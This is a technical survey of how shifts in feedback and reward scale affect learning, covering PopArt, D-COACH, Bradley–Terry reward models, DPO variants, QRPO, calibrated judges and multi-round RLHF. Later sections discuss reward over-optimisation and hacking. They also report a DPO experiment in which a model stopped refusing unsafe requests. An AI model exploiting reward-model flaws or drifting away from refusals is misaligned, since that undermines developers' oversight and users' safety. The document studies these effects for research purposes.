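PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". In one test, a network learned to predict numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. PopArt did much better than rescaling alone, which spoiled the predictions for ordinary numbers each time the huge one arrived. In 32 of 57 Atari games, a program with PopArt and unclipped rewards did at least as well as one with clipped rewards.

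Preserving the outputs is right if the large number is real, but it does not prevent the reversal when a trainer's scale changes. Imagine a robot that predicts 10 for staying and 2 for rolling forward, with μ = 6 and σ = 4, so the network's outputs are +1 and −1. The trainer then divides everything by ten, and the program updates μ to 0.6 and σ to 0.4:

| | Staying | Rolling forward |
|---|---|---|
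| Network output before the change | +1 | −1 |
| Prediction if the program preserves the predictions (PopArt) | 10 | 2 |
| Prediction if the program leaves the network alone | 1 | 0.2 |

PopArt keeps the old prediction of 2 for rolling forward, so the new praise of 1 will gradually pull the prediction for staying below it. Leaving the network unadjusted converts both predictions to the trainer's new scale, which keeps their order from reversing. If praise had fallen because the robot's behaviour got worse, rather than because the trainer's scale changed, PopArt would be right and leaving the network unadjusted would wrongly lower every prediction.

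PopArt is more useful for keeping the learning steps a sensible size, though how much it helps depends on the rest of the program. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, seemed to cancel out many differences of scale by itself.

### Updating old feedback

A learner that stores its experience can convert old feedback when the scale changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does this for a learner whose rewards come from a reward model. It trains the model on a teacher's choices between pairs of clips and stores the learner's experience with the model's predicted rewards. Each time the model changes, PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward so that the learner doesn't mix rewards from different versions of the model.

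In simulation, relabelling significantly improved how well a four-legged robot learned to walk. The teacher was a program with fixed preferences, so the experiment shows that relabelling helps when the model's estimates change, but it did not test a change in the teacher's standards. Relabelling cannot repair a reward model trained on feedback that mixes scales.

A program could use anchor items to apply the same idea directly to a trainer's ratings. If the trainer now rates the anchors at a tenth of their old values, the program can convert the stored 10 and 2 to 1 and 0.2 and refit the predictions, so that praise of 1 for staying produces no error.

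Research on D-COACH shows that reusing stored feedback unchanged can undo learning. COACH here stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, a different method from the COACH that treats feedback as an advantage. The trainer tells the robot which way to change an action, such as steering further left. The program shifts the action by a fixed amount in that direction and stores the result as a target. Suppose the robot steers 0, the right amount is 0.7, and each correction adds 0.2. The first stored target is 0.2. Once the robot has learned to steer 0.7, training on that target again pulls it back towards 0.2.

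In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues stored only the most recent corrections, up to 200 or 1,000 depending on the simulated task. The learner did better with a store when 20% of the corrections were wrong than it did without one when all of them were right. But López Bosque points out in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (2021) that a small store makes the network more likely to forget earlier lessons, while a large one contains more outdated targets.

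López Bosque's solution, BD-COACH, trains a second network to predict the trainer's feedback on any action in any state. When the program revisits a stored situation, it uses this network to predict the correction for the robot's current action. In three simulated tasks, switching to a harder description of the scene reduced D-COACH's success rate by about 20%, while BD-COACH's fell by only about 5% in two of them. The size of the store had less effect than would be expected if outdated targets were the problem, so they may not account for the whole difference.

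CLIC, the method in *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025), keeps old corrections useful by treating "further left" as a range of acceptable actions instead of an exact target. In the steering example, a correction made at 0 would still allow 0.7, so it would not pull the robot back. For ratings, the equivalent would be to store "staying was better than rolling forward" instead of 10 and 2.

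## Do preference comparisons remove the problem of magnitude?

Comparisons remove part of the problem. When people say only which of two responses to a prompt is better, their strictness doesn't matter, because a stricter standard lowers their opinion of both. But the program still turns their choices into numbers, and the spread of those numbers depends on how consistently people choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

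Reward models for language models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

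Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point. If a poem and a recipe answer different prompts, a score of 7 for the poem and 3 for the recipe doesn't mean the poem is better.

The size of the gap depends on how often annotators agree. If they prefer A 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 2, and if they prefer A 73% of the time, it is about 1. If a new pool of annotators has the same values but answers 40% of the questions at random, agreement falls from 88% to 73% and the gap halves. Random answers also shrink large gaps more than small ones. For a pair with 98% agreement, the same change lowers agreement to 79% and the gap from 4 to 1.3.

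Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write this dependence into the model by dividing the gap by a noise scale q:

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

Doubling both q and the scores leaves every probability the same, so we cannot work out the size of either from choices alone. A fitted gap of 1 might come from people choosing carefully between options that differ a little, or carelessly between options that differ a lot.

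The length of training also affects the gap between scores. Khorasani and colleagues note that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A single win is then treated as 100% agreement, which no finite gap can fit perfectly. The training loss for the pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so further training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap. The final gap depends on when training stops and how strongly other examples limit it.

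Annotator pools change during a project. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical vendor contract, which delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks serve partly to settle the instructions, and buyers expect to discard more of the early data. If annotators become more consistent over the contract, a reward model fitted to a late batch will have a wider spread of scores than one fitted to an early batch, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

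### Can a weaker win reverse the order?

For a single pair, a change in how often A beats B cannot reverse their ranking as long as A still wins more than half of the comparisons. If a reward model predicts that A will win 88% of the time and A now wins 73%, training narrows the gap between their scores from 2 towards 1, and A stays ahead.

A third response makes a reversal possible. Suppose the first session leaves these scores, and the noisier second pool compares only A with C:

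| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first session | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| After the second session, in which A beats C 73% of the time | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The update moves A and C towards each other by equal amounts and leaves B unchanged, so B overtakes A. This happens even though the second pool never compared A with B and A won most of its new comparisons. As with TAMER, the program is comparing A's new number with B's old one.

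This example gives each response its own score and trains only on the latest data. Refitting the scores to both sessions, with equal numbers of judgements for each pair in each session, would keep A ahead of B by about 0.14, down from 0.3. Asking the second pool to compare all three responses would help more, because the same level of noise would then affect every new gap.

### Preference strength brings magnitude back

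Annotators often report how much better one response is than another. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Many projects then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. This protects the program from changes in how annotators use phrases like "much better", but it also removes the difference between a decisive win and a marginal one.

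*Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its language model, offers an early example of a large project that kept the strength. Its training loss for a pair was

−log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

where A is the preferred response and m is a margin that the developers set by hand, larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, A must be one point further ahead to achieve the same loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes two other approaches. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. Another method uses soft labels, which turn each grade into a target probability, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%.

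These methods respond differently when an annotator becomes more reserved:

| Method | Role of preference strength | Can a weak preference for A narrow A's lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Sets how far ahead A should be | No |
| Scaled loss | Sets the size of the step | No |
| Soft labels | Sets a target probability | Yes |

With a margin or a scaled loss, every win pushes A further ahead, though a weak win pushes less. Soft labels work more like TAMER's predictions, because each label sets a target for the score gap. A 95% label corresponds to a gap of 2.9 and a 65% label to a gap of 0.6, so if annotators start saying "slightly better" where they used to say "much better", training moves the scores closer together.

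The numbers assigned to each grade of preference are also arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a project that used weights of 10, 3 and 1, which made a "much better" count ten times as much as a "slightly better". In HelpSteer2 it counted three times as much. *Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that such weights aren't justified by any model of how people choose a grade. It proposes ordinal regression, which predicts the probability of each grade and learns the boundaries between grades from the data. A program could learn separate boundaries for each session to account for changes in what "much better" means. But it would need some overlap between sessions, such as repeated pairs, to distinguish those changes from real changes in quality.

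### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the model's own probabilities as scores. The implicit reward of a response is

r(response) = β · log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt))

plus an amount that depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. As before, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit people's choices. A response has an implicit reward of zero, leaving out the prompt's amount, when the policy is exactly as likely to produce it as the reference model is.

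DPO can produce something close to the TAMER reversal. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a small training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the policy predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. Suppose the policy has learned to predict that A will win 88% of the time, but A wins only 73% of the time in the next session. Each step now makes A less probable until the prediction reaches 73%, even though A is still the clear favourite.

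This requires the reference model to stay the same. In the multi-round version of DPO that Kim and colleagues describe, each round starts by making the current policy the new reference. This resets all implicit rewards to zero, so the policy predicts 50% for every pair, and a 73% win rate for A raises A's probability. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) report in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Meta trained its Llama 3 models this way over several rounds.

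Resetting the reference keeps modest agreement from weakening a preference, but it also lets the same modest agreement strengthen that preference every round, without limit. If A wins 73% of the time in every round and each round fits that rate fully, each round adds another point to A's lead over B. After three rounds, the policy's preference for A is as strong, relative to the original reference, as if people had chosen A 95% of the time.

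The single-comparison datasets that Khorasani and colleagues mention make the reversal less likely, even with a fixed reference. If A wins its only recorded comparison, its win rate is 100%, which is higher than any prediction. A fall from 88% to 73% could affect A only if people judged the same pair repeatedly or if the policy generalised from similar pairs.

### When a preferred response loses probability anyway

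DPO can make a preferred response less likely even when the feedback is consistent, because it can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses by lowering the probability of both. If the preferred response's log-probability falls from −10 to −12 and the rejected response's falls from −11 to −20, the gap grows from 1 to 8, but the preferred response becomes about seven times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

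Training on preference comparisons can make the preferred answer less likely. In one experiment, researchers used a single prompt and one-word answers to train a small model called OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so pushing "Never" down also pushes "No" down. The difference between their representations may have little to do with disagreement, so words with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

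The effect was also large in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. The researchers then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop.

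In these experiments, preferred responses disappeared because the responses were similar. The preferences never changed, though a developer who saw this happen might suspect that annotators had become less enthusiastic. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also affects prompts the model did not train on, and notes that common datasets make it more likely by pairing similar answers to the same prompt.

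### Anchoring the implicit reward

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives each response its own target to stop displacement. Its loss keeps a comparison term and adds two squared errors, which pull log(π / π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the preferred response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. The preferred response should therefore become more likely than it was under the reference model, rather than losing probability more slowly than the rejected one.

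In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% with DPO and 34.9% with Cal-DPO. They think DPO does badly on such tasks because the preferred response is often the correct answer, so losing it hurts performance.

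Cal-DPO fixes the zero point relative to the reference model, but the size of the reward still depends on how often people agree. If people choose A 88% of the time, the squared-error loss sets A's target at 5 in 88% of cases and −5 in the rest, for an average of 3.8. At 73%, the average is 2.3. If the reference model stayed the same, a noisier second session would lower A's probability here too, though the average target would stay positive. Xiao and colleagues trained on fixed datasets and did not test a change between sessions.

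Khorasani and colleagues address the spread instead. They argue that noise differs from prompt to prompt, for example because some prompts are unclear, so the program should estimate a separate q for each one. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the training prompts into five groups, and train five temporary policies, each on four of the groups.
2. Use each temporary policy to compute the implicit reward gaps for the group it did not train on.
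3. Compare those gaps with margins based on how strongly annotators preferred the winner, and train a small network to predict q from the prompt. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2.
4. Fix the network and train the final policy. In the most successful version, the program divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, subtracts the margin from the gap, and then divides by q.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a separate reward model scored this policy's responses above DPO's on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.6% for a version with q fixed at 1. Without the length adjustment, learning q made almost no difference (55.8% against 54.8%). Each method was trained only once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would appear in repeated runs.

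The method is not designed to correct a change between sessions. It forces the values of q to have a geometric mean of 1 across the training prompts, so it can represent one prompt as noisier than another but not a whole project as noisier than the last. It also takes the prompt as input but no information about the annotators. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted q may reflect errors in the temporary policies as well as disagreement among people.

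They also prove when margins can be used to determine the noise scale, provided the program already has the scaled values to be explained. The margins must not reduce to differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C fail this condition because they are the differences between A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. If the margin for A over C were 1 instead, the condition would be met. The proof also assumes that the margins are in known, constant units, which would be false if "much better" changed meaning between sessions.

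### Training a policy on absolute scores

Some developers prefer to avoid comparisons. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that comparisons are expensive and become harder to make as models improve, whereas users readily give single responses a thumbs up or down. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), fits the policy to a score r for each response:

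τ · log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt)) ≈ r − V(prompt)

Here τ has the same role as β, and V is a value that a second network learns for each prompt. DRO reduces the squared difference between the two sides. In tests with T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters, it did better than KTO, another method that trains on single responses.

DRO does reward regression with the policy's own probabilities as its predictions, so a smaller score can undo earlier learning. Suppose τ is 1, V is 1, and response A has a score of 3. The policy fits this score by making A's log-ratio 2, so A is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. If A then gets a score of 2 in a stricter session, the target log-ratio falls to 1, and training lowers A's probability even though its score is still above V.

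V can absorb the change, but it needs new scores for other responses as well as A. If the program scores only A and corrects the policy and V by equal amounts, V falls to 0.5 and A's log-ratio to 1.5, which balances the equation again. A rival that earned 2.8 in the first session would still have a log-ratio of 1.8. If the reference model rated the two equally likely, the policy would now favour the rival. Once the program also scores the rival, at 1.8, V can fall by the full point and A's log-ratio can return to its earlier value.

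Richemond and colleagues prove a limit on how far an incorrect V can distort the policy, and the limit tightens as V improves. They did not test scores from more than one session, so the example shows only what their equations allow.

### What quantile scores change

QRPO, a method by Matrenok and colleagues, replaces the raw score with a rank. Before training, it generates responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. During training, it gives each response a quantile, the share of those reference responses that score no higher. If a response scores 9 and the ten reference responses scored 1 through 10, its quantile is 0.9.

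The quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. This lets Matrenok and colleagues calculate the right value to subtract, which DRO has to learn. The policy's target becomes

log(π / π_ref) = (quantile − threshold) / β

With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.77, so a response that beats 70% of the reference model's responses loses probability even though its score is good. This is deliberate, since the policy should concentrate on the best responses.

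Quantiles solve the problem of scale only if the same scorer rates both sides. Imagine that a new scorer halves every number:

| What the program does | Score of the response | Reference scores | Quantile | Effect with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 9 | 1 to 10 | 0.9 | Target above the reference probability |
| New scorer, old reference scores | 4.5 | 1 to 10 | 0.4 | Target below the reference probability |
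| New scorer rates the reference responses too | 4.5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.9 | Same target as in the first session |

The published algorithm computes the reference scores once, before training, so developers who changed the scorer would have to recompute them. Any change that kept the scorer's ranking would then have no effect, even if it stretched high scores and compressed low ones.

Quantiles discard some information about size, since a response that barely beats the best reference response gets the same quantile as one that is far better. Matrenok and colleagues used between one and three reference responses per prompt for their best chat models. With only one, the quantile is either 0 or 1, which is effectively a comparison. QRPO still did well on a set of programming problems, where its solutions passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the initial model.

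As a policy improves, most of its responses beat the old reference responses, so their quantiles cluster near 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference between rounds. A response that was once exceptional may then be average and receive a target below the threshold, because its quantile, like an advantage, depends on what the model can already do.

### Calibration and consistency

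A scorer is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Scores are consistent across sessions if the same answer keeps the same score. A scorer can have either property without the other. If it rates every answer 0.9 every week when only 60% are correct, it is consistent but badly calibrated. If a well-informed judge gives an answer 0.9 and a less informed one later gives it 0.6, both may be calibrated, but a reward-regression learner would still receive a lower reward for the same answer.

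The term "calibrated" also causes confusion with Cal-DPO, where it means that implicit rewards have the same scale as the true rewards, not that they are probabilities of being correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested calibration in the usual sense. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a mathematics problem and an answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct, without seeing the solution. The program asks the question with the options in both orders and averages the results. It then adjusts the probability p with two numbers, a and b:

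reward = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed. They used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. At each step, the model gave eight answers to each of 32 problems, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their problem. Other runs changed only the reward:

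| Reward | Correct answers on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The ordinary judge received the same two-number adjustment but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. Its average calibration error during training was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the decision judge. Their policies differed by only 1.3 points in test accuracy, which may be chance. The difference is small partly because the training method uses only differences among answers to the same problem, so an error shared by all eight answers cancels out. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could add little.

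A further experiment shows that a scorer can lose its calibration without changing. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems it usually got wrong. The judge and its two numbers stayed the same, but its average probability was now 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. With partial credit for sound early steps, correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than between the 1 and 0 given by the answer key. The policy reached 74.1% on the test problems, and one trained on the answer key reached 75.3%, though this difference may also be chance.

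Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled hard answers. They did not try this in training, but a similar correction with 100 labelled programming answers reduced the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. Their evidence comes from one training run per reward, only on mathematics, and they work for the company that built the judge.

Recalibrating in every session would also give successive judges a common scale, since a score of 0.8 would always mean the same rate of correct answers. A particular answer's score could still change, because judges can differ in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration also needs labels that stay fixed. Mathematics has answer keys, but labels for a quality such as helpfulness would have to come from people, whose standards can shift too.

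## What happens when a reward model's scale shifts between rounds of RLHF?

If a new reward model gives scores that are closer together, RLHF can weaken a behaviour that the policy learned in an earlier round, even if the new reward model still scores that behaviour highest. This happens because the KL penalty keeps the same weight while the differences between rewards shrink, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The effect follows from the mathematics of the penalty, but the main experiments on repeated rounds all change something else at the same time, so they don't show how large it is in practice.

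### The best policy for a given reward model

RLHF maximises the average penalised score, r − β · log(π / π_ref), where r is the reward model's score. At the best possible policy, every response to a prompt has the same penalised score. If one response had a higher penalised score than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the average. Writing c for the shared value and rearranging gives

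π = π_ref · exp((r − c) / β)

The value of c makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes only c, but multiplying every score by the same number changes the policy.

Suppose a language model can either admit that it doesn't know an answer or make a guess, and people prefer the admission. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an admission by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. If the reference model admits ignorance with probability 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. With β = 1, a gap of 4 multiplies those odds by about 55 and gives a probability of 0.86. The table adds two smaller gaps and two other reference models:

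| Score gap | Reference probability 0.5 | Reference probability 0.1 | Reference probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

All three reward models rank the admission above the guess. But the rarer the behaviour was in the reference model, the larger the share of it that disappears when the gap shrinks. The change can also be abrupt. With a reference probability of 0.1, a program that always gives the most probable response switches from the admission to the guess once the gap falls below about 2.2.

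Developers usually set β well below 1, and the experiments described in this section use values between 0.0001 and 0.05. With β = 0.05, the probabilities in the table would come from gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so a change of scale matters mostly when rewards are nearly equal. It can also matter for behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. With the same β and a reference probability of one in 10²⁰, a gap of 4 makes the behaviour almost certain, while a gap of 2 produces it about once in 400 responses.

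### Why ranking accuracy cannot detect the change

Developers often test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Halving every score doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher, so accuracy stays the same.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by a number is equivalent to dividing β, the weight on the KL penalty, by that number. Halving the scores therefore has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can still produce different policies.

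Lamparth and colleagues mainly study how to edit reward models to remove a bias, such as a bias towards long answers. Subtracting the part of the score explained by length also changes the overall spread of the scores. A policy trained on the edited model may then differ partly because of the change of scale, so they propose a version of the edit that corrects for this. In their training experiment, they penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its answers became shorter but also more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty changed which responses earned the most reward, so the experiment did not test a change of scale alone.

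They also describe a set of expert preferences for which the researchers estimated a separate slope for each annotator, then left the slopes out of the released labels. Anyone who trains a reward model on those labels cannot recover the differences in scale between the annotators.

Other tests can detect a change of scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If they choose it 98% of the time, the gap is too small. This check misses the change if the annotators themselves have become less consistent, because the smaller gap then fits their choices. Developers can still score a fixed set of responses with the old and new reward models and compare the spread of the scores.

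### How the loss differs from TAMER's reversal

Suppose the first reward model scores an admission of ignorance at 4 and a guess at 0, and training with β = 1 reaches the best policy, which admits ignorance with probability 0.86. Both responses then have a penalised score of 1.85. If the next reward model scores an admission at only 2, its penalised score drops to −0.15, while that of a guess stays at 1.85. Further training then lowers the probability of an admission to 0.45.

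As in TAMER, the better behaviour becomes less likely even though it still earns the higher reward. But TAMER compares a new number for one action with an old number for another, whereas here the new reward model scores both responses, so the two numbers are on the same scale. β remains from the earlier round, when the developers chose it to suit the old scores.

The loss also lasts longer than it does for a TAMER robot, which can recover from a uniform change of scale after a few mistakes. In RLHF, training is supposed to end at 0.45, so running it for longer only brings the policy closer to that value. The loss is limited, though, because the admission cannot become less probable than it was in the reference model as long as it has the higher score.

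If the gap instead grows to 8, the best policy admits ignorance more than 99% of the time. The increase also weakens the penalty against exploiting flaws in the reward model, which makes over-optimisation more likely.

### Moving the reference model

The penalty pulls the policy back towards whichever model the developers use as the reference. If they make the latest policy the new reference at the start of each round, a smaller gap cannot undo what the policy has learned:

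| Second-round gap | Penalty measured from the original model | Penalty measured from the first-round policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

The policy starts the second round at 0.86, so moving the reference turns a loss into a gain. These gains add up across rounds, as in multi-round DPO, and the policy can drift far from the original model.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference each round with weakening the penalty by lowering β. If every round reaches its best policy, resetting has the same optimum in round i as keeping the original reference and dividing β by i. With an unchanged reward model, multiplying every score by i also gives the same optimum. In the paper's experiment, however, resetting the reference worked better than lowering β round by round. The paper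 attributes this to the reset keeping the policy close to the good responses it found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty does not ensure.

### Real training may stop short of the optimum

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how much the strength of the penalty, β, matters. They continued training three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had already gone through RLHF, using a reward model that gave more credit for formatting, such as headers and lists. They ran 400 steps at each of three values of β and compared the results with runs that used a control reward model.

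Raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 roughly halved the eventual increase in formatting, from 7.4 to 3.9 on the measure used. If training had reached the best policy, the increase should have fallen to about a quarter of its original size. During the first 30 steps, changing β made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training acts as if it had a second, hidden penalty, perhaps because programs take steps of finite size and limit each update's size. They estimate the penalty's strength at about 0.0065. In a later test, they estimated 0.0029 after raising the reward for formatting and zero after lowering it, so the explanation does not fit every case.

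With a hidden penalty, halving the scores would no longer be the same as doubling β. If β is 0.005 and the hidden penalty is 0.0065, the total is 0.0115. Doubling β raises the total to 0.0165, about 1.4 times as much. Halving the scores has the same effect on the final policy as doubling the total, provided the hidden penalty stays the same. A change of scale could therefore matter more than the usual formula suggests. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since they varied β and kept the scores on one scale.

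Scale also affects the speed of training. Their main training method, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so closer scores produce smaller steps. If a round is short, training may end well before the policy has lost as much as the formula predicts.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

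In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy of 410 million parameters and reward models that mostly had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on its choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

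They compared ways of combining the data, combining the reward models and choosing where the policy starts. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, though the gains flattened after three rounds. The most reliable approach was to train each reward model on the data from all rounds to date and restart the policy from the pre-RLHF model. Policies that moved far from the starting model ended up with negative scores from the large model in the first round, but by the fourth round, policies that had moved equally far still had positive scores.

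Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. Once a policy had over-optimised, later rounds didn't repair it, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after so much training.

This study does not isolate the effect of scale. Each round used a newly trained reward model, so the spread of scores could have changed, but the training data and the responses the model favoured changed too. The researchers also standardised the scores before measuring how far each reward model differed from the large one, which removes differences of scale from that measure. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was very weak, with β = 0.0001. Under the optimal policy, a score gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by e¹⁰⁰, so halving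 the scores would rarely change which response the policy favoured. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

### Reusing old comparisons for a new policy

A reward model is trained on one policy's responses, and its scores become less reliable as further training changes the responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) correct for this without collecting new data. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. They also make the current policy the new reference policy, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate on that policy's responses.

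They tested the method on summarising online posts, with a large reward model again standing in for people. Ordinary PPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With three stages of the new method, the figure was 73.6%. Both figures are averages over three runs.

A further test separated the parts of the method, with one run for each version:

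| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, with the reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The full method doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because retraining the reward model may have changed its scale but also changed which responses it scored well. The second row is more informative because the reward model stayed the same. In theory, moving the reference policy under a fixed reward model has the same effect on the best policy as enlarging the scores, and here it accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Adjusting β, the penalty strength, in ordinary PPO should also work like rescaling the scores, but Ackermann and colleagues could not match the full method that way. The choice of reference policy seems to matter as well as the strength of the penalty, though single runs are weak evidence.

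### When the policy shapes its own reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a feedback loop between the policy and the reward model, in which the policy's responses become the data for the next reward model. If the policy keeps producing responses that the reward model overrates, retraining on them can reinforce the error. Ordinary training ignores the policy's influence on the next reward model because it treats the current one as fixed. The researchers call the resulting failure alignment collapse. To prevent it, they add a correction that lowers the reward for a response if the reward model seems to be overrating it.

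They first showed the collapse in a small simulation where the right answer was known. Ordinary training moved towards that answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

They then ran 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt, and the program trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. Another language model supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model. On 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, a judge preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one 440 times and the ordinary one 256 times, with 121 ties. This version of the correction used the preference model's judgements to find overrated responses. A more practical version, which estimates the error from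 changes between successive reward models, won 242 comparisons and lost 201.

A uniform change of scale cannot explain the ordinary policy's weaker results, because the program picked the highest-scoring of eight responses, and halving all eight scores would leave the same response on top. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the failure to the data that the policy generates, and they did not test scale separately.

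The practical correction could be sensitive to scale. It treats a shrinking score gap as a sign that the previous reward model was overconfident. If the gap shrinks only because the new reward model uses a smaller scale, the correction will lower the reward for a response that deserved its high score.

### An experiment that equalised the scale

Wang and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of a reward model's scale from those of its preferences. Besides the runs with different penalties, they trained eight edited reward models that each gave more or less credit for features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries. A ninth, the control, kept the original preferences. They continued training six policies with each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs.

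For each run, they measured undeserved reward, the amount by which the original reward model's score exceeded that of two stronger judges. They left out two edits that made responses far too long. A forecast made before training ranked the other six by their effect on undeserved reward. This ranking nearly matched the measured order over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the measured order had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77.

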